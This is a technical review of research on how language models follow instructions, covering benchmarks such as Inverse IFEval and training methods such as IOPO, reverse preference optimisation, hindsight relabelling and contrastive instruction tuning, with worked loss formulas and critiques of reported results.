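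The benchmark has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, in eight such categories. Experts wrote the first questions, language models produced many more from them, and experts reviewed the result. Other language models grade the answers. The researchers checked these judges against scores verified by human experts, and raised their accuracy from 88% to 98% by choosing a separate judge and prompt for each category.

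On the English questions, OpenAI's o3 at its high reasoning setting scored highest, at 75.66, and the non-thinking Qwen3-30B-Instruct scored lowest, at 30.43. The thinking version of Qwen3-30B scored 49.21. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 also did best in its thinking mode, a cleaner comparison because only the mode changed. Qwen3-235B-Instruct ranked fifth on the ordinary IFEval benchmark, whose instructions concern things like length and required keywords, but fifteenth on the inverted one.

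The researchers call the cause cognitive inertia and trace it to the annotators' conventions. That is plausible, but they did not train models on different conventions to see whether the failures changed. Their scores also mix the four failures. A model that puts two errors in a sentence where it should put three may be bad at counting its own errors. In the category the researchers call question correction, no explicit instruction opposes the default. The example question is how many televisions two workshops make in 20 days at 36 and 40 a day, with four options that don't include the correct answer, 1,520. The model is supposed to point this out, but one that picks 1,519 has arguably followed its instructions. Half of the eight models the researchers compared in detail scored below 30 in this category.

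The differences between the English and Chinese results are relevant to the effect of wording. The researchers translated their questions so that each category has the same number in both languages. When asked for deliberately wrong answers, the thinking version of Qwen3-235B scored 58.42 in English and 94.62 in Chinese. It could evidently give wrong answers on request, so inability is an unlikely explanation for its English failures.

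Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, asked models to play a middle-school student who is bad at maths. Teachers might want such a character so that real students can practise explaining things to it. The researchers ran each model three times on 100 word problems from the GSM8K dataset. They first used a single sentence saying that the student performed below average, but the outputs were identical to those for an above-average student, so the instruction had no effect. They then wrote a long description of the student's difficulties and explicitly asked for realistic mistakes.

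With this description, OpenAI's o1 still answered 99.0% of the problems correctly, the same as without a persona. Accuracy fell 4.6 points from 96.6% for GPT-4-turbo, 18.3 points from 97.6% for GPT-4o, and 25 points from 99.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The paper says most models dropped by less than five points, but its table shows that only three of the seven did. After the researchers asked each model to criticise and revise its first response, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell to 27.0%, while o1's did not change.

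o1's final answers were correct even when it played a weak student, but its reasoning changed. A second model compared each pair of responses, one for the strong student and one for the weak, and rated the contrast in reasoning from 1 to 3. The pairs from o1 averaged 2.7. Its weak student hesitated and made arithmetic slips, then noticed them and finished with the correct number. The researchers suggest that training had taught such models to correct their mistakes, including those they make on purpose. Measuring accuracy alone would have missed the instruction's effect on o1's reasoning.

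Adding detail to the prompt weakened the instruction's effect. When the prompt also gave the student's race, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy as a weak student rose from 74.0% to between 88.0% and 89.7%, depending on the race. An example of a weak student's answer raised it to 93.3%. However, the instruction did not specify how many problems the student should get wrong, so there is no correct accuracy, and a weak student could solve most of the problems. Farajidizaji and Raina's doubled answers give a firmer standard.

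### Newer models

Scores on *Inverse IFEval* have risen slightly. ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) reports 78.9 for GPT-5 at its high setting, 70.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 80.6 for Gemini 3 Pro and 80.3 for ByteDance's own Seed1.8. The *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) reports 80.9 for Gemini 3 Flash and 77.1 for ByteDance's Seed2.0 Lite. GPT-5 scored 73.72 in English and 76.02 in Chinese in the original study, so three or four points of any apparent gain may come from differences between test runs. The best score has risen by about five points, of which perhaps one or two are real. By comparison, Gemini 3 Flash scores 93.3 on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students. ByteDance ran these tests itself and helped to build *Inverse IFEval*, though the results don't favour its models much.

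In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler request, to give only the answer. They tested six widely used models, open and commercial, on yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions, and had another model judge whether any text before the answer contained a step of reasoning. Five human annotators agreed with the judge's verdicts 98.8% of the time on average. With its thinking mode off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote out reasoning in 99.9% of its open-ended responses. Strict answer-only prompts are a better test of whether models follow instructions, because turning off a mode is not an instruction. Across the five models whose thinking can be fully disabled, these prompts raised the share of open-ended responses containing only an answer from almost zero to roughly 40%.

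Accuracy on those questions also fell by about 15 points. A model that works out an open-ended answer as it writes may not be able to give the answer without the working, so some of the remaining 60% probably reflects inability more than habit. This explanation fits the results on yes-or-no questions, where models complied most readily and accuracy stayed relatively stable. It also fits a further experiment, in which the researchers rewrote the open-ended questions to include candidate answers and got answer-only responses much more easily.

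Both of these tests assume that all models have the same default. Two benchmarks measure each model's default. *ReFormBench* (2026) gives a model a question with no formatting request, identifies the features the model chose for its response, and then requests something different. *ReFormBench* describes *Harness-IF* (2026), a test of coding agents that includes Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as working in a similar way. *Harness-IF* withholds a rule to see what the agent does, then checks whether it complies with rules that oppose such defaults. Both benchmarks leave out the instruction, as the navigation experiments did, and use the result to choose which instructions to test. A stricter version for agents keeps the situation fixed and changes only the goal.

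### What instruction tuning teaches

Two experiments from 2023 and 2024 tested what models learn from the instructions in their training data. The models were far weaker than today's, so the results don't show how well current models perform, but the reasons they conflict still matter.

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, used more than 800 language tasks, each with a written definition and examples. They trained a 770-million-parameter model on some tasks and tested it on others. In one condition they cut the definitions of classification tasks down to the list of permitted labels and deleted the definitions of most other tasks. Models trained and tested this way did almost as well as models with the full definitions. In another condition they kept the definitions but paired each training example's input with a wrong output. This made almost no difference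 with up to 50 training items per task, though models with correct examples did slightly better at 200.

They then asked where the benefit of tuning came from. The untuned model matched the correct answer 12.78% of the time on classification tasks. After training on a single item per task, it matched 43%, and its share of outputs that were valid labels rose from 27% to 97%. Random guessing among the valid labels matches 42.6%, so nearly all the early gain could have come from learning which words count as an answer. With 200 items per task the score reached 52%, so the model eventually learned something beyond the format.

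The finding also held for a larger model, LLaMA-7B. It scored 59.19% on classification after training with full definitions and 56.61% after training with stripped ones, and it lost about three points on generation tasks as well. But Alpaca, a version of LLaMA already tuned on varied requests, did use the definitions, at least on generation tasks. When Kung and Peng removed them only at test time, its score on those tasks fell from 44.40 to 34.80.

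The experiments with stripped definitions kept two worked examples of the task in the prompt, which weakens the conclusion that tuned models don't follow instructions. The examples often reveal the task by themselves, so a model can do almost as well without using the definition. Kung and Peng also say that pretrained models may already have some understanding of instructions, and that they did not study this.

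Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, studied this by removing the instructions from tuning entirely. They trained two pretrained models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, on 1,030 good responses with the instruction left blank, a method they call response tuning. They then gave the models ordinary requests, and another language model compared the answers with those of a model tuned on the same responses with instructions included. A win rate of 50% would mean equal quality. Response-tuned Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of the time, and the untuned version won 2.4%. For OLMo-7B the figures were 43.7% and 4.7%.

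Training that contains no instructions can't teach a model which response belongs to which instruction. Hewitt and colleagues concluded that the pretrained model might know this already, and tested it by checking how often

p(response | instruction) > p(response′ | instruction)

where response is the right one for the instruction and response′ a good response to some other instruction drawn at random. A model that disregards the instruction gets this right half the time, since neither response has an advantage on average. Untuned Llama-2-7B got it right 80.4% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 77.4%. For OLMo-7B the rates were 74.5% and 74.3%. Instruction tuning had not improved the matching at all.

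Untuned models nevertheless fail to answer requests, because they find something else more likely than any answer. A base model that reads "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" may well continue with a request for a cake recipe, as a list of such requests would. Suppose it gives that continuation a weight of 90, a tiramisu recipe 1 and a poem 0.01. If response tuning multiplies the weight of everything that looks like an answer by 1,000, the weights become 90, 1,000 and 10, and the recipe has a 91% chance. The boost was the same for the recipe and the poem, and the preference for the recipe came from pretraining. As a formula,

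p_tuned(y | x) ∝ p_base(y | x) · g(y)

where x is the instruction, y the response and g(y) a boost that doesn't depend on x. Real tuning need not work exactly like this, but Hewitt and colleagues built a model that does. They wrote three rules by hand, which gradually raise the probability of stopping, discourage repetition and adjust the probabilities of 15 words. Multiplying these into Llama-2-7B's predictions gave a win rate of 24.4%.

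Narrow training also worked to a degree. Llama-2-7B won 22.9% of its comparisons when tuned only on poems and 23.7% when tuned only on school maths, though neither dataset contained ordinary requests. When tuned on chess games, it won 2.1%, no better than the untuned model. The poetry model wrote poems when an instruction resembled those in its training data and otherwise gave general answers. One objection is that the pretraining text may have included instructions with responses, but results were similar for OLMo-7B, whose developers had not deliberately included any. Another is that responses often begin by restating the question, which would let a model learn which responses fit which instructions from the responses alone. With such openings removed, OLMo-7B still won 43.3% of its comparisons.

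### Why the two findings pull apart

Kung and Peng's result suggests that models make little use of instructions in tuning. Hewitt and colleagues' result is compatible with that, but they concluded nearly the opposite about the finished model, which in their experiment follows instructions that were not in its tuning data. Most of the difference comes from the tests. On classification tasks with visible labels and worked examples, a model that ignores the definition can score as well as one that uses it, so those scores are weak evidence about whether the model can follow instructions. On open requests, a good answer to a different question would lose nearly every comparison, so the model must use the instruction to win 43% of them. The size of the pretrained models may also matter, since Kung and Peng ran most of their experiments on a model about a tenth the size of Llama-2-7B.

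Navigation agents mostly lacked this pretraining. An agent trained on one set of houses has to learn from that set how words relate to movements. Robot models such as π0.5 are in between, because they start from models pretrained on images and text but learn to move from demonstrations. When Fang and colleagues hid the instruction at random during the training of π0.5, it later ignored its instructions more. Hiding every instruction from Llama-2-7B lowered its win rate by only a few points. The two tests are very different, and the robot's scenes already made the instruction largely redundant, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

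A pretrained language model therefore seldom needs to be forced to use its instruction to choose a topic. It does still need to be forced to obey instructions that call for a response the boost g(y) works against. Tuning on good responses makes correct, explained and neatly formatted answers more likely whatever the user asked. When a user requests a wrong option or a physique guide without lists, the model's preference for that unusual response has to outweigh the boost. This reading fits the steep fall in failures between the 4B and 27B Qwen models if larger models understand unusual instructions better, but none of these studies varied g(y) and measured the result.

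Instructions also control only part of what robots do. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) reports that five of six models completed the intended task in 92.0% to 96.0% of episodes with its instruction and in 2.5% to 9.0% without one. Yet with an empty, neutral or nonsensical instruction, five of the models still completed some task in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes. The instruction determined which task the arm did, but the scene could lead it to do one even without a meaningful instruction. Similarly, a request to a language model determines the subject of the response, while habits from tuning strongly influence the manner.

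More training on ordinary requests with good responses would mostly teach a model to match responses to requests, which it already does. The model's habitual manner would suit nearly all of these examples, so it could lower its loss on them without attending to any instruction about manner. Examples force the model to use its instructions when they pair one input with two instructions and the habitual response is right for only one of them. Small models failed almost every such item in Farajidizaji and Raina's multiple-choice and sentiment tests, so they might need these examples for familiar tasks as well as strange ones.

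## Training on the same response under a different instruction

Preference training compares good responses with bad ones. Developers can add pairs of instructions to this training to teach a model to tell two instructions apart. How well this works depends on which comparisons they make.

Suppose a user asks for a formal reply to a wedding invitation, and an annotator prefers a polished formal reply to a rude, garbled one. The garbled reply is an output negative. It would be worse under almost any instruction, so the comparison may not teach the model anything about formality. To make an instruction-swapped negative, the developer pairs the polished reply with an instruction to answer casually and trains the model against that pairing.

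### What ordinary comparisons teach

Output negatives can also teach a model to use its instructions. If short replies win under some instructions and lose under others, the model has to use the instruction to predict the winner. Output negatives teach little when the losing replies share a fault that is visible without the instruction. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) argues that vague instructions lead to uninformative comparisons, because models respond to them with few strong candidates and many trivial failures.

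Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, tested what reward models learn from ordinary comparisons. They collected pairs of similar requests, each with its own good response. For example, one request asks for the primary colours in subtractive colour models (cyan, magenta and yellow), and its partner asks for those in additive models (red, green and blue). They trained reward models from LLaMA-7B on ordinary preference data for the same kinds of task. When given one request and both responses, the reward models chose the right response 53.6% of the time. When given one response and both requests, they chose the right request 49.4% of the time. Guessing gives 50% on either test. Three of the researchers, voting by majority on 100 items, scored about 82% on both.

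When requests were similar, these reward models had learned almost nothing about which response belonged to which request. The untuned Llama-2-7B in Hewitt and colleagues' experiment did much better, at 80.4%, but its wrong responses were taken from other instructions at random, so the topic was usually enough to identify the right response. Shen and colleagues used models that are small by today's standards, and newer reward models probably do better. Their remedies, which replaced words with synonyms during training and averaged scores over similar examples, raised the two figures only to 57.3% and 54.1%. Neither remedy involved training on swapped instructions.

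### The four cells

Input-output preference optimisation (IOPO), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, does train on them. It starts from two instructions, x₁ and x₂, that differ in some of their constraints, and two responses, y₁ written for x₁ and y₂ written for x₂. They form four cells:

| | Response y₁ | Response y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction x₁ | fits | does not fit |
| Instruction x₂ | does not fit | fits |

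DPO compares two cells in the same row, and an instruction-swapped negative compares two cells in the same column. IOPO compares the diagonals. It treats the two matching cells as one group and the two mismatched cells as another, and adds up the rewards in each. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, then gives the probability that the matching group is better:

p = e^[r(x₁,y₁) + r(x₂,y₂)] / ( e^[r(x₁,y₁) + r(x₂,y₂)] + e^[r(x₁,y₂) + r(x₂,y₁)] )

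Dividing the top and bottom by the top gives p = σ(D), where

D = r(x₁,y₁) + r(x₂,y₂) − r(x₁,y₂) − r(x₂,y₁)

and the loss is −log σ(D). Zhang and colleagues write the same loss as −log σ((Π₁ + Π₂)/2), with

Π₁ = [r(x₁,y₁) − r(x₁,y₂)] + [r(x₁,y₁) − r(x₂,y₁)]

Π₂ = [r(x₂,y₂) − r(x₂,y₁)] + [r(x₂,y₂) − r(x₁,y₂)]

The two left-hand brackets add up to D, and so do the two right-hand ones, so the loss counts D twice and then halves the total. It therefore has no separate input term, although they describe the left-hand brackets as preferences over outputs and the right-hand brackets as preferences over inputs.

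To see what D measures, split the reward into three parts:

r(x, y) = a(x) + b(y) + c(x, y)

Here a depends on the instruction alone, b on the response alone (its general polish, for example), and c on how well the two fit. D adds and subtracts each a and each b exactly once, which leaves

D = c(x₁,y₁) + c(x₂,y₂) − c(x₁,y₂) − c(x₂,y₁)

D changes only with the fit between instruction and response. The boost g(y), which makes answer-like text more probable whatever the user asked, cancels, and so does the instruction-only term in the DPO reward. The instruction-only term would not cancel if one compared a single response under two instructions.

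The table gives a simplified example, with β set to 1 and no frozen reference model, so each reward is just a log-probability. The blind update makes y₁ more probable under both instructions, while the other update does so only under x₁.

| | Start | After blind update | After update that uses the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ under x₁ | −10 | −7 | −7 |
| y₂ under x₁ | −9 | −9 | −9 |
| y₁ under x₂ | −10 | −7 | −10 |
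| y₂ under x₂ | −9 | −9 | −9 |
| Ordinary margin for x₁ | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | +3 |

Both updates raise the ordinary margin for x₁ from −1 to +2 and lower the DPO loss on that comparison from 1.31 to 0.13, so DPO on x₁ alone can't distinguish them. The four-cell loss stays at 0.69 after the blind update but falls to 0.05 after the other.

DPO can also prevent the blind update if the training set contains both rows. Raising y₁ under both instructions changes the margin for x₂ (the lead of y₂ over y₁) from +1 to −2 and increases the total DPO loss on the two rows from 1.63 to 2.25. A blind model's two margins are always equal and opposite, so its total loss cannot fall below 2 ln 2, about 1.39. Training on the paired instructions is therefore enough to force the model to condition on them, with or without the four-cell loss.

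The two losses treat habits differently. The DPO loss on both rows is low only if both margins are positive, whereas the four-cell loss depends on their sum, D. Suppose a model strongly prefers formal replies, so that its margin is +6.5 when the user asks for a formal reply and −3.5 when the user asks for a casual one. D is 3 and the four-cell loss is only 0.05, but the model still favours the formal reply when asked for the casual one. The instruction shifts the model's preference but fails to override its default. DPO assigns the second row a loss of 3.53, so it keeps training against the habit.

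### How much of IOPO's gain comes from the pairing

Zhang and colleagues had Qwen2-72B-Instruct elaborate simple requests into a training set of 119,345 instructions, with an average of 4.36 constraints each. To create preference data for the DPO baseline, the same model wrote a deliberately worse response to each instruction. For IOPO, it edited the constraints so that the existing response no longer complied, then wrote a new response to the edited instruction. The researchers kept only new responses that the model rated as fully compliant, and had it check each set of four instruction-response pairs.

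IOPO therefore differs from DPO in its data as well as its loss. The IOPO data contains twice as many instructions, and its negatives are good responses to a neighbouring request instead of bad responses to the same one. To separate the effects of the data and the loss, Zhang and colleagues also ran DPO on the paired data, which they describe as IOPO without the input preference. Another version used only the instruction-swapped comparisons. The table gives scores in per cent on IFEval, whose instructions a program can check, and on two multi-constraint tests, TRACE (the researchers' own) and ComplexBench. The IFEval column uses the strict criterion.

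| Base model and training | IFEval | TRACE | ComplexBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, before training | 51.6 | 54.5 | 68.1 |
| DPO, ordinary data | 52.7 | 67.2 | 70.9 |
| DPO, paired data | 56.7 | 67.1 | 71.3 |
| Swapped comparisons only, paired data | 55.1 | 66.7 | 71.0 |
| IOPO | 59.9 | 68.9 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 74.3 | 52.9 | 63.2 |
| DPO, ordinary data | 71.5 | 69.2 | 70.8 |
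| DPO, paired data | 77.9 | 69.0 | 70.1 |
| Swapped comparisons only, paired data | 77.3 | 69.6 | 69.2 |
| IOPO | 78.2 | 70.7 | 71.8 |

On IFEval, most of IOPO's gain over ordinary DPO comes from the paired data, which accounts for 4.0 of the 7.2 points with Qwen2-7B and 6.4 of the 6.7 points with Llama-3.1-8B. For Llama, the remaining 0.3 points amount to about two of the benchmark's 541 prompts. Ordinary DPO also lowered Llama's score below its starting point, and the paired data reversed that loss.

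The other two tests show a different pattern. The paired data made no difference on TRACE, while the four-cell loss added 1.7 to 1.8 points. On ComplexBench, the paired data added 0.4 points with Qwen and lowered the score by 0.7 with Llama, while the four-cell loss added 1.3 and 1.7. IOPO beat DPO on the paired data in all 16 comparisons the researchers report, so the loss seems to help, though usually by a point or two. They don't report how much scores vary between repeated training runs, so individual differences of that size are hard to judge. None of these benchmarks focuses on instructions that go against a model's habits, where the algebra suggests that DPO on both rows should have the advantage.

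At the same batch size, IOPO needed twice as much memory as DPO and four times as much as ordinary fine-tuning, because it holds four instruction-response pairs at once. Training took 34.3 hours, compared with 26.3 for DPO and 14.5 for fine-tuning. These figures don't include the work of writing and checking the extra instructions and responses.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that saves memory by keeping only Π₁, which is 2r(x₁,y₁) − r(x₁,y₂) − r(x₂,y₁). It needs about one and a half times DPO's memory, and its average score was 2.03 points above DPO's and 0.48 below the full method's. But the parts of the reward that depend on the response alone no longer cancel. For a blind model, r(x₂,y₁) equals r(x₁,y₁), so Π₁ equals the ordinary DPO margin, and the blind update in the example raises it from −1 to +2. The model can therefore lower its loss without using the instruction, unless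 the training set also includes each group with the two instructions exchanged.

### Reversing the constraint that a response broke

IOPO needs a second good response, which is hard to obtain when an instruction has many constraints. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) avoids this need by changing the instruction to fit an existing response. Among five responses sampled per instruction from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at least one satisfied every constraint for 59% of instructions with fewer than five constraints, but for only 23% of those with five or more.

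Suppose an instruction has six constraints, A to F. One response satisfies A, B, C and D, and another satisfies D, E and F. An ordinary preference pair would favour the first response, which satisfies more constraints, but this would also train the model to break E and F, which only the second satisfies. Reverse preference optimisation replaces E and F in the instruction with their opposites, so that "fewer than 200 words" becomes "at least 200 words". The first response now satisfies all six constraints and the second satisfies only D, so the gap between them grows from one constraint to five.

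The researchers then do the same for the other response by reversing A, B and C. This gives the same four cells as before, with two instructions and two responses, where each response is right for one instruction and mostly wrong for the other. The method applies DPO to each row, and a model that ignores the instruction can't get both rows right. The loss also includes a margin that requires responses to be further apart when they differ on more constraints.

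SysBench tests whether models follow standing instructions over five turns of conversation. Llama-3.1-8B satisfied every constraint in 55.87% of instructions before training, 66.67% after DPO and 71.27% after the reversal method. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 68.11%, 75.12% and 81.76%, compared with 81.71% for GPT-4o. On Multi-IF, which extends IFEval to three-turn conversations, the 8B model scored 2.5 points higher with the reversal method than with DPO.

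More training data doesn't explain the difference. DPO scored 66.80% with 20,000 pairs, and the reversal method scored 70.90% with 5,000. Without the margin, the 8B model scored 69.77%, so the margin accounts for about a third of the gain over DPO. Huang and colleagues did not test how much of the rest comes from removing misleading comparisons and how much from pairing opposite instructions. They argue that their data is easier to prepare than IOPO's, but they did not compare the two methods experimentally.

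The researchers checked 500 reversed constraints by hand and found 85.2% perfect, 4.0% slightly wrong but acceptable and 8.4% unacceptable. The remaining 2.4%, such as a statement that the audience is high-school girls, could not be reversed. In a typical bad reversal, "Replies must end with an exclamation mark" became a rule that replies must end with a full stop. A reply that ends with a question mark breaks both rules, but the method would label it perfect under the second.

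### Rewriting the instruction after the fact

Hindsight relabelling gives a failed response an instruction that it did fulfil. The idea comes from hindsight experience replay, a 2017 robotics method that treats the place a robot actually reached as its goal. *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies it to text. The model answers a question under a standard instruction, and a script checks the answer and writes a new instruction that matches the outcome. A wrong answer therefore also becomes an example of an instruction followed correctly. The model then trains on the relabelled examples with ordinary supervised learning.

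They added a loss to stop the model from giving the same output whatever the instruction. With oᵢ as an output and xₖ as the k-th input in a batch of n, the loss for that output is

−log [ P(oᵢ | xᵢ) / Σₖ P(oᵢ | xₖ) ]

The denominator sums the probability of the same output under every input in the batch, so the other inputs serve as instruction-swapped negatives. Anything that raises that probability by the same factor under every input cancels, because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. A model that ignored its input would have a loss of log n, where n is the number of inputs in the batch.

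But each xₖ contains a question as well as an instruction. The model can lower this loss by matching answers to questions while ignoring the instruction, just as an agent in DAIL could use the scenery to reject a wrong instruction. Ruling that out would require varying the instruction while keeping the question fixed.

The researchers tested the method on 12 reasoning tasks with FLAN-T5-large (770 million parameters). The model averaged 67.7% after training, up from 26.8% before. A method that trains on correct answers only averaged 56.2%, and fine-tuning on the right answers averaged 64.1%. More than half of the 11-point lead over the 56.2% baseline came from two tasks about tracking shuffled objects. The ablations removed other components but not the contrastive loss, so its contribution is unknown.

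Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Failures as Successes*, built a version for instructions with many constraints. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model generates responses and gets a reward for good ones. A response earns a reward of 1 only if it satisfies every constraint, which weak models rarely manage. For each instruction q, the method samples six responses and chooses two failures. It deletes the constraints they missed to produce an easier instruction q′, and then rewards the response under q′ while training on the original too. The researchers show that the objective therefore includes the terms

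α₂ π(y | q′) − β₂ π(y | q)

for each replayed response y, with positive weights α₂ and β₂. The same text counts in the model's favour under the easier instruction and against it under the full one. This is an instruction-swapped negative with a useful property, since a checker has already found that y breaks q.

Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.6% on IFEval before training, 77.3% after reinforcement learning that rewarded each constraint separately, and 81.0% with hindsight replay. On IFBench, a harder test, the scores were 26.2%, 31.6% and 35.8%. Replaying randomly chosen failures gave 79.5% on IFEval, so over half of the 3.7-point gain from hindsight replay came from replaying any failures, and the rest came from choosing which ones to replay.

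Their DPO baseline lowered Qwen2.5-7B's IFEval score from 72.6% to 66.9%, but raised another model's. GPT-5 wrote every preferred response in the training pairs, and Qwen2.5-7B wrote every rejected one, so a model could lower the loss by imitating GPT-5's style regardless of the instruction. This could explain the drop, but the researchers did not test it.

### When a response fits both instructions

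A swapped negative is useful only if the response is wrong for the other instruction. Suppose x₁ is "Book me a table for Friday" and x₂ is "Book me a flight for Friday". If y₁ is "What time would suit you?", it is a good response to both, which makes it a false negative under x₂. Training against it teaches the model not to ask a sensible question. Refusals and general advice cause the same problem, because they often fit many requests.

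The four-cell loss tolerates some responses that fit both instructions. Suppose a response scores 2 under an instruction it fits and −2 under one it doesn't. When each response fits only its own instruction, D is 8. If y₁, a clarifying question, fits both instructions but y₂, a flight booking, fits only x₂, D is 4 and still has the right sign, whereas comparing only y₁ under the two instructions would give a true difference of 0. But the four-cell loss keeps falling as D grows, and one way to raise D is to make the clarifying question less probable under x₂, so the damage is smaller but does not disappear. If both responses fit both instructions, D is 0 and the loss trains the model to produce a difference that shouldn't exist.

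IOPO's method for creating x₂ is likely to produce false negatives. The model added constraints to x₁, deleted them or revised them, with each operation equally likely. If x₁ asks for a story and x₂ adds a limit of 100 words, any story that satisfies x₂ also satisfies x₁. If x₂ instead deletes a constraint, the response to x₁ already obeys all the remaining constraints, so it can't break x₂, even though the prompt told the model to make sure that it would. Only a revised constraint can make each response wrong for the other instruction. The final check of the four cells may have removed many of these pairs, but the IOPO paper gives no count.

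Even so, training on a pair with an added constraint can be useful, since a model should be more likely to write a short story when someone asks for one. DPO on both rows would train the model to prefer the long story under x₁, even though the short one is equally acceptable there. The four-cell loss can offset a poor margin in the x₁ row with a good one in the x₂ row. This might be why IOPO did slightly better on the same data, though nobody has tested this explanation.

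Reversal is safer in this respect, because a response can't satisfy both a constraint and its exact opposite. Hindsight replay is also safer, because it trains against a response under an instruction only if the response fails a check for that instruction. Both methods still depend on a language model's judgement for instructions that a rule can't check.

People also find close pairs hard to label. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, each instruction is to paraphrase a different tweet, but both tweets are about EJ Manuel being the first quarterback picked in the 2013 NFL draft, so a paraphrase of one could nearly pass as a paraphrase of the other. The researchers themselves scored about 82% on the test, which suggests that some of the "wrong" pairings were not clearly wrong.

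*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a vision-language model to guess which instruction a failed robot attempt actually carried out. A separate query then checks the guess and can return "unsure", in which case the attempt earns little or no reward. Developers could run the same check on each swapped pair of texts and drop the doubtful pairs. For software agents, the check would have to cover individual steps too, since two different goals may both begin with opening the same file.

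Dropping doubtful pairs also tends to remove the ones that teach fine distinctions, because a checker is most likely to be unsure about those. Random swaps are rarely false negatives, since a recipe seldom answers a question about tax, but they mostly teach a model to match topics, which pretrained models already do fairly well.

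## Contrastive instruction tuning and what its negatives teach

Training on swapped instructions teaches a model to distinguish requests that look alike, but users also need it to treat requests the same way when they differ only in wording. *Contrastive Instruction Tuning* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that Alpaca could give entirely different answers to two wordings of one question, and introduced a training method, CoIN, to prevent this. Like preference training, CoIN compares positives with negatives, but its negatives keep the instruction and change everything else.

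### How CoIN works

Each training example has an instruction, an input and a correct output. The instruction might be "Is this sentence grammatical?", with the input "She has three cats" and the output "yes". The positive keeps the input and output but rewords the instruction, perhaps as "Decide whether the following sentence is acceptable English". A negative keeps the original instruction but has a different input and output, such as "She have three cats" and "no".

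The model reads the whole example, and Yan and colleagues take its hidden state at the last token (the internal numbers from which it would predict the next token) as a representation h of the example. Write h⁺ for the representation of the positive, hⱼ⁻ for that of the j-th negative, and sim for cosine similarity. The contrastive loss is

L_ctr = −log [ e^(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) / ( e^(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) + Σⱼ e^(sim(h, hⱼ⁻)/τ) ) ]

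The sum runs over the other examples in the training batch. The constant τ is 0.05, so small differences in similarity have a large effect on the loss. The loss is low when the reworded example lies much closer to the original than any negative does.

The model also trains on the standard instruction-tuning loss L_ent, the average of −log p over the tokens of the correct output. The total loss is L_ent + w L_ctr. The weight w is the ratio L_ent / L_ctr, which makes the two terms the same size, and it is recomputed at each step and treated as a constant. Yan and colleagues cap w at 1,000. Their printed formula takes the larger of 1,000 and the ratio, but they call 1,000 an upper bound, so the formula should take the smaller. Accuracy fell when they set the cap far higher.

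### What CoIN improved

The researchers started from Alpaca and took about 52,000 examples from 25 datasets in the FLAN collection, a large set of language tasks rewritten as instructions. Each dataset already had ten human-written instruction templates, so they could make a positive by switching templates. The comparison model was Alpaca trained further on the same data with the ordinary loss alone.

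PromptBench tested the models on ten datasets from GLUE, a collection of tasks such as judging sentiment and grammar. For each dataset, the models received six clean instructions, plus versions with altered characters, replaced words, a random string at the end, or a full rewording. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Test instructions | Alpaca | Further ordinary tuning | CoIN |
|---|---|---|---|
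| Clean | 52.0 | 69.2 | 71.1 |
| Altered characters | 46.3 | 65.6 | 69.4 |
| Replaced words | 45.0 | 63.1 | 67.5 |
| Random string added | 50.4 | 65.8 | 68.8 |
| Reworded | 52.7 | 67.9 | 69.4 |

Yan and colleagues report an average gain of 2.5 points over ordinary tuning, though the averages in their table give 2.9. The gain was smallest on reworded instructions, at 1.5 points, although rewording was the only kind of variation in the training data. It was largest, at 4.4 points, on instructions with some words replaced.

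The test included only tasks that the models had trained on, with new instructions, so that an unfamiliar task could not cause a failure. But a model that recognises the task from the input can answer correctly without the instruction, so it looks robust when the instruction is damaged. The gains on damaged instructions could therefore mean that CoIN helped Alpaca to understand them or that it made Alpaca depend on them less. A test with blank instructions would have helped to separate these explanations, but the researchers do not report one.

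Alpaca is also very weak by current standards, though sensitivity to wording persists in newer small models such as the 9B Qwen3.5.

### An encoder that ignores the instruction

A model can bring the contrastive loss close to zero even if its representation depends only on the input and output. A positive has the same input and output as the original, so their representations are identical and their similarity is 1, the highest possible value. Every negative has a different input and output, so the model can place it far away. With 60 negatives at a similarity of 0, the loss is log(1 + 60e⁻²⁰), or about one ten-millionth, so using the instruction as well would lower it by almost nothing.

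Representing the instruction can even raise the loss, because every negative has the same instruction. Suppose a share s of the representation encodes the instruction's meaning and the rest encodes the input and output. The positive still has a similarity of 1, but each negative has a similarity of s. With 60 negatives, the loss is about 0.003 when s is 0.5 and 2.2 when s is 0.9, so the penalty is negligible until the instruction dominates the representation.

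The contrastive term therefore teaches paraphrase invariance but cannot force the model to use the instruction. Any pressure to do so comes from the ordinary loss, and only where similar inputs occur with different tasks. The FLAN data contains some such inputs, such as sentence pairs that may come with the question of whether they mean the same thing or whether one implies the other. But a film review nearly always comes with a question about sentiment, which a model can learn to answer without reading the question.

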